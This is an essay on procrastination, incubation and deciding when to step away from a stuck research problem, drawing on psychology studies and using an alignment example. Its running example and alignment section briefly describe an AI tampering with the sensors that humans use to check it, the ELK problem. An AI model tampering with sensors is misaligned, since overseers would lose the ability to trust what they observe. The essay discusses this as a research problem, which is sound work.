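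An obvious remedy is to set oneself deadlines. The best-known evidence that this works was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that the journal retracted it after outside investigators found signs of data tampering. Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated one of its studies in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* and found that deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. Deadlines could still help a particular researcher, but these studies are not good evidence that they will.

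The small lemma scores highest. If the theorem depends on it, she is making progress by the most attractive route. If it is a peripheral result that she can prove by Wednesday, working on it is a way of avoiding the theorem. The formula gives the lemma the same score in both cases because it doesn't account for how one task affects another.

The formula is too simple in other ways. A low expectancy may be accurate, in which case putting the theorem down is good judgement. The formula also has no separate term for dread, although lowering the value can represent some of it. The temporal decision model, which Garg and Chen both used, instead weighs the unpleasantness of doing the task against the value of having done it. Neither model has an obvious place for the pleasure of working on a problem for its own sake, which is why many people became theorists. Nobody can measure a theorem's value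 as a number, either. The formula is best used to see whether a change would raise or lower motivation, and a researcher can't rely on it to decide what to work on.

### Work that takes the place of the problem

Some forms of procrastination are harder to recognise than checking email. In Science Focus' *Experts have found the one emotion that causes procrastination*, Sirois points out that people also procrastinate by doing laundry or reorganising the spice rack, and may tell themselves they are being productive. Researchers can believe this more easily, because much of what they could do instead of the work they are avoiding is also research.

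Matuschak (2022), in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, describes this from his own experience as a design researcher. He borrows the mathematician Bill Thurston's description of mathematics as staring into a fog of confusion until it clears. When progress is slow and he can't see how to proceed, he flinches and looks for something he can do. He starts building a prototype too early, feels compelled to do more background reading, or becomes absorbed in tractable but peripheral details. Each of these is brief, but he can spend weeks constantly busy without ever looking at the fog long enough to see anything.

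He thinks this comes partly from expecting the wrong pace. He had spent years in the technology industry, where he got used to finishing things, and research felt dull by comparison even when it was going normally. Reading a paper gave him something more immediate. This largely fits Steel's formula, since someone who starts reading a paper will almost certainly finish it, probably within a few hours.

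He was also afraid. When he made no visible progress, he began to wonder whether the idea was any good, and then whether he was. Forcing himself to continue made the fear worse, because it might make his incompetence more obvious. So he would repair his mood by switching to something that produced visible output, such as a prototype or a set of notes.

Matuschak flinches less from a problem when he is curious about it than when he sees it as a task to get through. If he can't frame the problem in a way that makes him curious, he thinks it best to drop it for now. That is sensible, but somebody avoiding a problem could use the rule as an excuse, since dread can easily drive out curiosity.

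His account is one person's introspection, though he keeps unusually careful records of his attention, and he says his strategies aren't meant to generalise. He also accepts that prototypes and notes are sometimes the right thing to work on. This makes displacement in research hard to detect. A theorist stuck on the two cameras might read ten papers on causal models. By the third she has an idea to try, but trying it might show that it doesn't work, so she opens the fourth. The papers are relevant, so her avoidance looks like ordinary research.

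### Ugh fields

Matuschak notices himself flinching, but some people may flinch too early to notice. Roko Mijic introduced the term "ugh field" for this in a post on the LessWrong forum that the index page *Aversion* dates to April 2010. The idea is that someone who has had enough bad experiences in some area of life starts to feel bad as soon as she thinks about it. The discomfort spreads backwards from the failure to the attempt, and then to the first thought of making an attempt. Eventually her mind turns to something else before she has considered the subject at all.

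*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* explores a possible reason for avoidance. Suppose you see a yellowish blob out of the corner of your eye. You can only find out whether it is a lion by turning your head, but seeing a lion may be unpleasant. Most people would turn their heads. Yet people who suspect they are behind on their taxes often can't bring themselves to open their budgeting software, and their finances get worse. Looking is an action, so a bad enough result can discourage it, even though looking doesn't change the facts.

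For a theorist, the equivalent of opening the budget might be rereading page 14, where she suspects the induction fails. If it does, she lost two months' work when she made the mistake, but she won't feel the loss until she rereads the page.

The ugh field is a forum writer's idea and is much less well tested than mood repair. If the idea is right, though, guilt is a less reliable warning sign of avoidance. Mood-repair research describes people who know what they are putting off and feel bad about it. Someone with a well-established ugh field may go for weeks without feeling guilty because the problem never comes to mind, and she could easily mistake this for a good rest.

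### Flinching from the hard part of alignment

Some alignment researchers believe that much of their field has turned away from its hardest problems in this way. Suppose Carol sets out to solve ELK, the problem behind the two cameras, and finds no way to tell the diamond from the hack. Being stuck on it is unpleasant, particularly if she believes a lot depends on solving it.

Then Carol sees that she could set up simulations in which an AI sometimes tampers with its sensors, label the cases where it did, and train a detector to catch them. The project would give her a dataset, a score to improve and probably a paper. But she can label the tampering only because she knows where it happened, and the original question was about cases in which nobody knows. She may not have decided to give up on those cases, but each week she has something more promising to do.

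A field can also drift toward problems that give results even if nobody in it is avoiding the hard ones. One researcher might spend a few months on ELK, learn why it is so hard, realize she has made no headway and move into AI policy. Another might spend those months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. He gets some small but tangible results and carries on. After a few years, most of the people left in the field are working on problems that give results, whether or not these are the problems that matter. Critics who tell this story think the first researcher understood her situation better than the second understood his.

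Defenders of the tractable work reply that this dismisses it far too confidently. ELK being hard in the worst case doesn't show that every partial or untidy solution will fail. A proof of impossibility would be a reason to abandon a whole approach, but they think nobody has one for ELK or for debate, and a researcher who stops at the first serious obstacle may be the one giving up too early. They also point out that for years many experts dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching and thought that making them bigger was hardly research. That work looked like a way to avoid the real problem, but it turned out to be a large part of the answer.

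Others worry more about the theory than about the experiments, because people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning when they don't regularly check it against reality. A theorist who refuses to work on anything tractable may spend years on the hard problem and be wrong about it.

The critics can answer some of this, since they don't claim that all tractable work is avoidance. Their test is whether a result would still be useful once somebody had solved the rest of the problem. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, may well pass, and people on both sides have agreed that it might. Carol's detector would pass if it also worked on kinds of tampering she hadn't thought of, but not if it had only learned the quirks of her simulations.

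The defenders seem right that tractability alone isn't a sign of avoidance. "Flinching" is also too easy an accusation, because it fits anyone who works on something easier than the accuser would like. It concerns Carol's motives, which other people can't see, and it is more useful to ask about her project. If she can explain what she would learn from a working detector about the cases nobody can label, then the detector is part of her work on ELK, even if she was relieved to think of it. If she can't answer without changing the subject, she has probably stopped working on ELK.

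### Can procrastination itself help?

There is serious evidence that procrastination sometimes helps, although the research on mood repair treats it as a failure. Shin and Grant ran two experiments in which participants worked on a business problem with funny videos within easy reach. In the first, 119 undergraduates had to propose an online business for a student entrepreneur. In the second, 126 graduate students had to think of a way to make as much money as possible in three hours, starting with $10. Everyone had 30 minutes for the task. Shin and Grant put one, four or eight videos on the task page and linked to the rest, so everyone could watch the same nine.

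Raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment then scored each proposal for creativity from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Videos on the page | Minutes watching (first, second experiment) | Creativity (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9, 1.2 | 3.21, 2.42 |
| Four | 7.8, 7.4 | 4.48, 3.21 |
| Eight | 12.0, 12.1 | 3.36, 2.06 |

This is an inverted U, in which the people who delayed a moderate amount made the most creative proposals. They outscored the other groups by 0.50 to 0.74 standard deviations, more than the average benefit of a break in either of the big meta-analyses. Shin and Grant think this happens because people who start at once settle for an obvious idea, while people who start late rush to finish.

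The second experiment suggests how the delay may have helped. Most people assume that they have to invest the $10, so they think of lemonade stands. When the same exercise was a real class assignment, the most successful team ignored the money. They saw that their most valuable asset was a few minutes in front of the class, and they sold those minutes for $650 to a company that wanted to recruit students. In Shin and Grant's middle group, 30% of the ideas didn't assume that the $10 had to be invested, compared with 20% and 22% in the other two groups. People in the middle group also drew on a wider range of knowledge.

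In the field study, 170 employees of the Korean furniture company reported how much they put off each of their main tasks, and 27 supervisors rated their creativity. Among employees who neither enjoyed their work nor needed new ideas for it, more procrastination went with less creativity, with no inverted U. Shin and Grant think people need either interest or a demand for new ideas to keep the problem in the back of their minds while they do something else.

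A theorist normally chooses a problem because it interests her, and she can't solve it without a new idea. But that interest may be the first thing she loses when she starts avoiding the problem, and Shin and Grant suggest that an employee who has lost interest in a task is likely to treat time away from it as an escape.

The evidence has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. The second experiment assigned whole sessions to a condition, but the analysis treated the students as if each had been assigned separately, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. The field study covered only a single point in time, so it can't show whether procrastinating made anyone more creative. No direct replication or correction seems to have appeared. *Creative procrastinators (2020)*, an earlier pair of studies, had mixed results. People who procrastinated passively, rather than by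 choice, rated themselves as less creative, but experts rated their work as more creative.

The popular claim that procrastinators are 28% more creative comes from a different experiment. According to Fortune (2016), Shin asked one group of students to write business proposals immediately and told another to put off coming up with ideas. This was closer to an ordinary incubation experiment than to a test of procrastination, because the students who waited had been told to.

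It is also hard to say what "moderate" would mean for a theorist. In the experiments, it meant seven or eight minutes out of 30, and twelve was too many. Shin and Grant say the range will depend on the task's length and complexity, and that nobody has worked out how. They studied only tasks with deadlines, and they attribute much of the harm from long delays to the deadline. Without a deadline, a theorist might avoid the last-minute rush, but nothing would force her to start.

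More importantly, they didn't study why people delayed. They ask whether procrastinating because you are dissatisfied with your first ideas is better than procrastinating because your self-control failed, and leave the question open. That distinction is very close to the one between incubation and avoidance. Their results suggest that some delays people would call procrastination are useful, but a researcher can't tell from the results whether her own delay is one of them.

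A proof also has to be correct, whereas the students could hand in an idea without showing that it would work. Most of the work in a proof comes after the idea, and a single bad step can make the rest worthless. The employees who procrastinated more also got less done, so a theorist who gains an idea but loses the weeks she needed to check it may not be better off.

Reframing is the part of the result most likely to carry over, because theorists often get stuck on an assumption they didn't know they were making. But the students were free to change the problem, so ignoring the $10 was legitimate if it made them more money. A theorist who drops an inconvenient condition may have found a better way to see her theorem, or she may now be proving a different one. In the two-camera problem, she can give up the assumption that the answer must lie in the sensors without changing the question, but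 considering only cameras that nobody can hack replaces it with a much easier one.

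## Before the break: deciding whether to stop

Before taking a break, a researcher can't know how it will turn out, but she can begin to judge it by how much work she has done and why she wants to stop. Mark McGuinness's rule, that procrastination comes before hard work and incubation after it, depends only on the work. On Wishful Thinking, he suggests that people who catch themselves idling ask whether the initial phase of hard work is in front of them or behind them.

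McGuinness thinks incubation starts only when people have worked hard and can get no further by conscious effort. His example of procrastination is the novelist Margaret Atwood, who was terrified of blank pages and used to spend her mornings worrying before plunging into the manuscript in a frenzy at about three in the afternoon. He thinks procrastination usually comes with this sort of anxiety, and with guilt.

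Sio and Ormerod's finding that breaks help more after longer preparation fits McGuinness's rule. Gilhooly's brick experiment doesn't, because the students who took their break before doing any work did best. By the rule, they were procrastinating, but they had no opportunity to put the task off, because an experimenter had sent them away and then put the task in front of them.

A theorist eight months into a proof always has hard work behind her, so the rule is more useful if she applies it to the obstacle she is facing now. Suppose that this morning she saw that the two-camera problem might look different if her model included time, so that a hack had to happen before it could affect a camera. She hasn't written that model down. She still has the hard work on this step to do, and if she goes for a long walk, she is probably avoiding it. If she has spent four days on the model and every version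 has reduced to the old one, a walk is easier to defend.

She still has to decide whether she has reached a standstill, and people tend to think they have reached one too early.

### The feeling of having run out of ideas

Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, ran seven studies of how well people judge what they would gain by carrying on. In one, 24 students spent ten minutes thinking of original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner, guessed how many more they would think of in another ten minutes, and then worked for those ten minutes. They listed about 22 ideas at first, expected 10 more, and produced 15. They were right to expect a slowdown, but it was much smaller than they predicted. Raters also found the later ideas slightly more original (1.88 compared with 1.76, on a scale from 1 to 3).

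Lucas and Nordgren repeated this with other tasks, mostly online and with four minutes for each period. The table gives the average number of ideas or solutions.

| Task | First period | Expected in the second | Produced in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving food and drink | 21.8 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 12.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Words from a set of seven letters | 29.7 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
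| Advertising slogans | 7.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Word puzzles of the "party" type | 9.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Endings for a comedy sketch | 6.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Arithmetic problems, one study | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Arithmetic problems, another study | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

People estimated their own performance at arithmetic quite accurately, probably because they could see how fast they were progressing. Someone looking for an idea fails repeatedly and can't tell whether she is close. Lucas and Nordgren think she takes this difficulty as a sign that she has little left to find. In the word-puzzle study, the people who had found the first four minutes hardest underestimated themselves most. Difficulty didn't predict underestimation in arithmetic, but the correlations between difficulty and underestimation in the two tasks did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this part of the explanation is weaker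 than the evidence for the underestimation itself.

The comedy endings came from 45 performers at a sketch festival, who had about seven years' experience on average. They also underestimated how many they would write, though by less than one ending. Performers with more training or experience were no more accurate.

In the last study, people earned 2 cents for each idea about how a charity could raise money. After four minutes, they could pay a fee to continue for another four or switch to an unrelated task that paid nothing. The researchers told them that earlier participants had averaged five more ideas, worth 10 cents. Even so, 30% refused when the fee was 1 cent, and 62% refused when it was 6 cents. The refusers earned 17 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for a control group who had to continue and paid no fee. The comparison is a little unfair because the control group had twice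 as long to earn money and the refusers may have had fewer ideas to offer. But a single idea would have more than covered the 1-cent fee. People who had found the work harder were more likely to stop, even after the researchers controlled for how many ideas they had already produced.

Lucas and Nordgren (2020), in *The creative cliff illusion*, then asked whether people also misjudge how good their later ideas will be. Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021) describes several of the eight studies. In one, 165 people who had worked for charities predicted how creative they would be in each minute of a five-minute session. They expected to get worse, but independent raters found that they got better. Another 191 people made the same mistake when they judged their creativity after finishing. In a cartoon-caption contest for students and alumni of a comedy school, entrants who believed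 the best ideas come first submitted fewer captions, and fewer of their captions impressed the judges.

People who often did creative work were less pessimistic and expected their creativity to stay about the same. In another study in *The Creative Cliff Illusion*, telling people about the illusion weakened it. A theorist who knows these results may therefore be slightly better at judging when to stop.

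The 2015 studies covered tasks of only 4 to 20 minutes, and Kellogg Insight's *Think You're Out of Creative Ideas?* (2016) acknowledges that they don't show what happens over hours, days or weeks. One of the 2020 studies, however, ran over several days and found the same result. A more important limit for theory is that most of these tasks rewarded people for every additional idea, while a theorist's tenth idea for a proof may be useless. The word puzzles are a better comparison because each has a correct answer, and people solved over a third more of them than they had expected to.

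A theorist could run a small version of the experiment on herself. When she feels that she has run out of ideas, she writes down how many new things she expects to try in the next half hour, then keeps working and counts them. If she expected none and tried three, she would have stopped too early. After doing this ten times, she would have some evidence of how reliable that feeling is, which she couldn't get from taking breaks.

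### Choosing the moment

Other experiments seem to support stopping when you feel like it. Scientific American's *The Danger of Seeing Breaks as a Form of Giving Up* describes one in which people had 18 minutes for three crossword puzzles. One group worked on each puzzle for six minutes straight, another had to switch puzzles every three minutes, and the third could switch whenever they liked. The third group solved the most and reported the fewest impasses. The group that had to switch also reported fewer impasses than the group that worked straight through, but didn't solve significantly more.

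In this experiment, an impasse meant wanting to give up, which partly measures frustration, so the timing of solutions is more informative. Of the 85 solutions, 63 came in the first three minutes, including 44 in the first minute. Later ones tended to come just after someone had returned to a puzzle. Staying with a puzzle after the first few minutes therefore produced few solutions.

Lucas and Nordgren compared what people expected from continuing with what they got, but didn't compare continuing with leaving and coming back, so their results don't contradict this. Suppose a theorist expects two new ideas from another hour at her desk but would in fact have four. She should leave if she would have five after working on something else and returning, even though she has underestimated what she would get by staying, and she should stay if she would have only three. The next hour looks equally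 unpromising to her in both cases, so she can't tell from the feeling that she has run out of ideas whether she should leave.

The crossword solvers also had little opportunity to avoid the work. They could leave a puzzle only for another puzzle, the whole session lasted 18 minutes, and the unsolved puzzles stayed in front of them. The experiment shows that people can choose a good time to switch between problems, but it doesn't show that a theorist chooses well when the alternative to her problem is answering email.

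Even the advantage of choosing when to stop is uncertain. Jackson Lu, Modupe Akinola and Malia Mason had people work on two creative tasks. Those who had to alternate continually did better than those who switched when they liked or switched once, halfway through. When other participants could choose a strategy, very few chose continual switching. FORRT's replication atlas entry *"Switching On" creativity* lists one replication attempt, in 2025, which succeeded. The tasks and the timing differed from those in the crossword experiment, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

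The three researchers told Columbia Business School that people who are "in a groove" are often producing versions of the same basic idea. This suggests that people could both give up too soon and switch too rarely because they go by how easy the work feels. They would stay with an approach while ideas come easily, even if the ideas are all alike, and leave it when ideas come slowly, even if the next one would be different.

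A better test is how much the recent attempts differ. A theorist who proposes a fifth camera and then a sixth would score well in a study that counted ideas, but her proposals are all versions of the same idea, which is a reason to stop. If her last three attempts were a new camera, a model with time in it and a proof that no method can work, she is not yet repeating herself, and it is probably worth carrying on, however hard it feels.

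There is also some reason to stop soon after getting stuck. In two experiments with word puzzles, researchers interrupted people before they got stuck, just as they got stuck, or after they had struggled on for a while. They then hid some of the answers in a different task. The hidden answers helped most when people were interrupted just as they got stuck, possibly because they had explored the puzzle by then but weren't yet so attached to their failed attempts.

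### A break that nobody planned

None of these experiments lasted as long as a researcher's typical break. The best evidence about breaks of several days comes from a manufacturer in the car industry, where a parts shortage unexpectedly stopped production in some plants. Schweisfurth and Greul (2023), in *Unexpected Interruptions, Idle Time, and Creativity*, compared the idled employees with others who kept working. Over the following three weeks, the idled employees submitted 58% more ideas for improving the firm's products and services. The researchers replicated the effect and found that it extended to the quality of the ideas.

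Schweisfurth (2021) said in *Unexpected Work Interruptions and Creative Performance*, a talk on an earlier version of the work, that the main stoppage gave people four paid days off. At that time, he put the increase at 46% and the rise in the ideas' value at 3%. The change from 46% to 58% suggests that the exact size of the effect depends on how the researchers analysed the data.

Other interruptions didn't help. Employees had fewer ideas after something urgent pulled them away and left them no idle time (22% fewer, in the earlier version). Holidays gave them idle time but produced no gain. Schweisfurth and Greul explain this by attention residue, the attention that stays on a task after someone has left it unfinished. On their account, people whose work stops without warning still have its goals in mind and time to think about them. People who go on holiday have usually decided to think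 about something else. Rest alone can't easily explain the pattern, because a holiday should provide at least as much rest as a stoppage.

This is only the explanation they consider most likely of the three they compared. The stoppage may also have given employees time to write up ideas they already had, or made them worry about the company and want to help it. Submitted ideas can't show what employees were thinking about at home.

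The result may not apply to a theorist. The employees weren't stuck on anything, and they could suggest any improvement they liked, while she needs one particular proof. They also didn't choose to stop, so the result doesn't help her judge what matters most, whether she is stopping because the problem has become unpleasant. She can't surprise herself with a break, but a planned one may still help, since Poincaré's omnibus idea came on a planned trip.

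If Schweisfurth and Greul are right, she can copy the practice of leaving with the problem still open and some free time to think about it. This fits better with the evidence that breaks work through forgetting if she tries to keep the question in mind and lets go of the approach that failed. For the two cameras, she might ask how a real diamond differs from a hack, and stop asking where to put the next camera.

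### Waiting until you feel like it

A researcher who puts a problem down often means to return when she has an idea or feels ready. In 1983, Boice published an experiment that bears on this plan. It involved 27 academics, in three groups of nine, and lasted about ten weeks. *Are you more creative when you're forced to work?* (2012) quotes an abstract that describes them as blocked writers who had sought treatment. Krashen, who re-analysed the data, says in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management* (2002) that none of them reported a block but all complained of difficulty finishing things.

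One group agreed to do no professional writing. The other two scheduled five sessions a week but at first wrote only when they felt like it. After that, one of them wrote at every session, whether they felt like it or not, and the other had to produce three pages per session or give $15 to an organisation they despised. Everyone recorded new ideas useful for their writing projects. Krashen took the figures for ideas from Boice's graphs.

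| Condition | Pages per day | New ideas per day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.09 | |
| Writing when inclined | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.21 to 0.32 | about 0.8 |
| Writing at every session | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Three pages or a penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

The people who didn't write had roughly one new idea every two or three working weeks. Those who switched from writing when they felt like it to writing at every session tripled both their pages and their ideas. Writers threatened with a penalty had the most ideas, but only about half as many per page, and they wrote barely more than the three pages required. Krashen therefore prefers regular sessions with a mild incentive, such as reporting output to someone else. Boice later recommended using as little pressure as will work, because harsh penalties can make people dislike writing.

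These were small groups, and the academics decided for themselves what counted as a new idea. Someone who spends more time writing also has more opportunities to notice one. But the people who wrote regularly reported about seven or more times as many new ideas as those who didn't write, which would be hard to explain by generous counting alone.

Boice's academics had writing to do and weren't doing it, whereas a theorist at an impasse may have worked every day for a month. Another month on the same lemma could deepen her fixation. His experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that the idea or the mood will come first and bring her back to work, but not a reason to avoid breaks.

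### What to write down before leaving

The evidence suggests a short procedure for leaving a problem. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, and the support for some steps is much better than for others. It takes about fifteen minutes and produces a note. For the theorist with the two cameras, the note might be:

- Obstacle: if one hack controls every camera, I can swap the diamond and the hack in the model and nothing changes.
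- Tried: a third camera and a fourth (the same hack controls them); preferring the simplest explanation (after the swap it is just as simple).
- Trouble: fixation. I keep changing the cameras.
- Question: what is true of a diamond that isn't true of a hack?
- Return: Thursday at ten. Start by listing three differences, without using cameras.

Naming the obstacle comes first because "I'm stuck on the diamond problem" leaves unclear what would count as progress. If a researcher can't name the obstacle, she may not have reached it yet, and another hour of work might help her more than a break.

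The list of attempts should include why each one failed, since she may forget the reasons during a long break. Writing the reasons side by side can also show her what the failures have in common before she leaves. In the example, every attempt failed because it treated the diamond and the hack alike, which is easier to see in a written list than by trying a fourth camera. The list also helps answer McGuinness's question, because if it has only one entry, from Monday, she probably hasn't done the hard work yet.

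She then has to work out why she is stuck. *Impasse-driven problem solving* argues that an impasse changes over time and has several dimensions, which may affect how people can resolve it. It helps to distinguish fixation from missing knowledge and fatigue. If she needs a result about causal models that she has never learned, she should read about it rather than take a week away, and write down what she is looking for so that she knows when to stop reading. If she is making mistakes in algebra that she normally finds easy, she is probably tired and needs a night's sleep more than a new approach. A break to overcome fixation makes the most sense when she is rested, knows the relevant material and still keeps returning to the same idea.

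If none of these applies, she may know exactly what to do next, such as rereading page 14, and not want to do it. This is the clearest sign of avoidance she is likely to get, so it would be sensible to do that one thing before leaving. Relief at deciding to stop is a much poorer sign, because leaving a hard problem is a relief whether or not it is time to leave.

Writing down the open question should make it easier to start again. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, interrupted people during simple planning puzzles. Those who had a moment to prepare beforehand lost less time when they resumed, but changing the visual cues in the meantime removed some of the advantage. Schweisfurth (2023), in *Not all interruptions are bad*, similarly recommends noting where you left off before you attend to something urgent. These interruptions were very different from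 a week away from a proof, but remembering where you were is, if anything, harder after a week.

Familiar cues can also bring back the wrong idea. In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) gave people misleading clues to some problems and later retested them in either the same context or a new one. People solved more of the problems after a delay, and the delay helped more in a new context. The theorist could use both findings by keeping the note but returning to it in a different room, with a blank sheet and without her old diagrams.

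The return time needs a date, an hour and a first action. The experiments don't establish how many days she should choose, and there is only poor evidence that self-imposed deadlines improve performance. But without a return time, she could be away for three weeks and still believe she was about to start again. If she has written "Thursday at ten" and it is now Friday, she knows she has stayed away longer than she meant to.

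## During the break: returning ideas, worry and drift

A theorist who puts her notes away on Monday, planning to return to them on Thursday at ten, will probably think about the problem in between. She may have an idea in the supermarket, lie awake wondering whether she is any good at research, or hardly think about the problem at all. The evidence only partly supports taking a new idea as proof that the break is working, and worry or a lack of thoughts about the problem as proof that it isn't.

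### Where ideas on stuck problems come from

Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, asked theoretical physicists and professional writers to keep diaries of their ideas. The first study had 45 physicists and 53 writers and lasted two weeks. The second had 27 physicists and 60 writers and lasted one week. Each night, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one. They reported what they had been doing and thinking about when it came, whether they had been stuck on the problem, and whether it had felt like an "aha" moment. They also rated the idea's importance and creativity from 1 to 7, and did so again six months later in the first study and three months later in the second.

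An idea counted as a product of mind wandering only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. The table gives the share of each type of idea that met both conditions.

| Type of idea | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 19.9% | 19.2% |
| On a problem that was going steadily | 13.9% | 9.2% |
| On a problem at an impasse | 26.2% | 19.7% |
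| Felt like an "aha" moment | 25.2% | 22.3% |
| Didn't feel like an "aha" moment | 15.9% | 16.4% |

Ideas on stuck problems were about twice as likely to come during mind wandering as ideas on problems that were going well, which is consistent with incubation. Even so, about three-quarters of the ideas on stuck problems in the first study, and four-fifths in the second, came while the person was working on or thinking about the problem. Some of these came away from a desk, since someone absorbed in the problem while washing up also counted as being on task. But over half of all the ideas in each study came while the person was actively pursuing the project.

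The share of ideas that come from mind wandering could also rise at an impasse without mind wandering becoming any more useful. Suppose a physicist normally has twelve ideas a month while working on a problem and two while her mind is elsewhere, so 14% come from mind wandering. If she gets stuck and has only six ideas a month while working, but still has two while her mind is elsewhere, the share rises to 25%.

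The diaries don't show whether people have more ideas per hour of work or per hour of mind wandering. Gable and colleagues asked people how long they had worked each day but didn't use the answers in this analysis. If a physicist works for eight hours, lets her mind wander for two, and gets a fifth of her ideas from mind wandering, the two are equally productive per hour. If she lets her mind wander for four hours and still gets a fifth of her ideas that way, work is twice as productive per hour. Gable and colleagues accept that mind wandering may be less efficient than work, but say it is notable that it produces ideas at all.

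They also say that about a fifth of ideas came during mind wandering for both physicists and writers, but their figures suggest a lower share for physicists. Physicists were doing something unrelated to work for only 18.8% of their ideas in the first study and 12.3% in the second, so the share that came during mind wandering can't have been higher. The comparison of stuck and unstuck problems is also based on few ideas, since the percentages imply that only about 27 in the first study and 15 in the second both concerned a stuck problem and came during mind wandering.

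The ideas from mind wandering were rated about as important as the others, differing by roughly a tenth of a point on average, and they held up equally well at the follow-up. People rated "aha" ideas more important than other ideas on the night they reported them, by 0.97 points in the first study and 0.68 in the second. By the follow-up, the ratings of "aha" ideas had fallen by about three-quarters of a point more than those of other ideas, so nearly all of the advantage had gone. Part of this drop is expected, because an idea that starts with a high rating has further to fall. Even so, a theorist who comes home from a walk certain that she has solved the problem should write the idea down and check it before deciding that the break worked.

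### The shower test

In *The Top Idea in Your Mind* (2010), the programmer and investor Paul Graham suggests checking whether a problem is still on your mind by taking a shower and noticing which topic your thoughts keep returning to. He thinks most people have one top idea at a time, which gets nearly all of this undirected thinking. They can't choose it directly, but they can influence it through the situations they get into.

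Graham noticed this when he was raising money for his company. The meetings didn't take much time, but he thought about money in the shower and so didn't think about anything else there. He is often wrong about what his top idea is, because he tends to assume it is the one he wants it to be. This makes the test useful to a theorist, who may sincerely believe she is incubating the diamond problem when she always thinks about her grant application in the shower.

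The test doesn't show whether the top idea deserves a theorist's attention. Graham warns particularly about money and disputes, which hold people's attention as well as an interesting problem does but have no substance. His example is Newton, who complained that defending his theory of colours had made him a slave. Newton's replies to his critics in Liège over the previous year had filled only fourteen printed pages. A theorist could easily spend a whole break preoccupied with an unfair referee report.

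If the diamond never comes up in the shower, she isn't necessarily avoiding it. She may have a sick child or a grant deadline that she should deal with first. Graham also goes too far when he calls this kind of thinking necessary for hard problems, because many of the physicists' ideas came while they were actively working. His earlier essay *Ideas for Startups* describes a more modest version, in which several founders talk about a hard problem and get nowhere, one of them has an idea in the shower the next morning, and they work out the details together.

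### Why an unfinished problem keeps coming back

If the diamond comes to mind in every shower, that may mean only that she hasn't finished with it. Masicampo and Baumeister (2011), in *Consider it done!*, reminded people of unfulfilled goals and then gave them unrelated tasks. Thoughts about the goals intruded while they were reading, and they did worse at anagrams. These effects disappeared when people were allowed to make a specific plan for the goal first. The plan had to be serious, since the people who later carried out their plans were the ones who had stopped having intrusive thoughts. Planning seemed to work even if people didn't feel better about the goal.

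So a theorist may think of the diamond ten times a day because she hasn't decided when to go back to it. She can test this by choosing a time to resume work and a first step. If the thoughts then stop, they were probably reminders. If they continue and contain new mathematics, she has better reason to think the break is helping.

This creates a possible problem for the advice to write down a return time before leaving. On Gilhooly's account of unconscious work, the goal has to stay active just below awareness, and a firm plan might deactivate it. If breaks instead work through forgetting, a few days without thoughts of the problem are what she wants. Masicampo and Baumeister report how a plan affects intrusive thoughts and performance on other tasks, but their results don't settle whether it affects the chance of solving a stuck problem later. A sensible compromise is to plan when she will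 return but not how she will solve the problem, which she couldn't plan anyway.

Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined the results of 38 publications and found that people did not remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, contrary to a common belief that psychologists call the Zeigarnik effect. For every 100 finished tasks that people recalled, they recalled 99 interrupted ones. The figure was 107 in relaxed settings but only 88 when experimenters emphasized achievement, for instance by presenting the tasks as a measure of intelligence. One explanation is that people prefer not to remember failures that threaten their self-image.

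Whether unfinished tasks stick in the mind is still an open question. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the psychologist Brian Scholl and two colleagues have recently studied why they do. Recalling a list of tasks when asked is also different from having one come to mind on a walk. But if a theorist treats each failed proof as a test of her intelligence, she may avoid thinking about the problem because it hurts, so even an important problem may not come back to mind on its own.

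Ghibellini and Meier did find that people tend to go back to interrupted tasks, with about 67% resuming them when given the chance. These were mostly puzzles and similar small tasks that were still within reach, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often theorists go back to theorems. Two details from the older experiments may matter more to her. In one, people told that they were doing well were more likely to resume, and someone at an impasse has been getting the opposite message for weeks. In others, people were less likely to resume a task the more closely its replacement resembled it. A theorist who spends her break on an easier version of the diamond problem may therefore lose some of her urge to return to the hard one.

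### Sorting the thoughts by content

What the thoughts are about tells her more than how often they come. Here are three that she might have about the two cameras.

| What comes back | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A thought about the mathematics | "Someone has to do something to hack a camera, but a diamond can just sit there." | The break may be helping, if the idea is new and survives checking |
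| A thought about her own failure | "Anyone competent would have solved this by now." | She is worried, which can happen in a good break or a bad one |
| A repeat of an old idea | "What if I put the fifth camera behind the diamond?" | The old approach hasn't faded yet |

The first thought gives her something to try. Her difficulty was that she could swap the diamond, d, and the hack, h, without changing the model. If h can be true only when someone has taken an action, a, and d has no such condition, swapping them does change the model. The idea may still fail, because people can also move diamonds, but she can write it down in one line and test it on Thursday.

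Repeats are sometimes hard to recognise. On Tuesday she might think of putting a scale under the diamond, which feels new because a scale isn't a camera. But if the same hack can also fool the scale, its reading is s = d OR h, the same as the cameras'. She will see this as soon as she writes it in her notation, but perhaps not while she is out walking. A repeat on the first evening is no cause for worry, since forgetting takes time. If she is still rearranging cameras in her head on Wednesday night, the break probably hasn't loosened her fixation yet.

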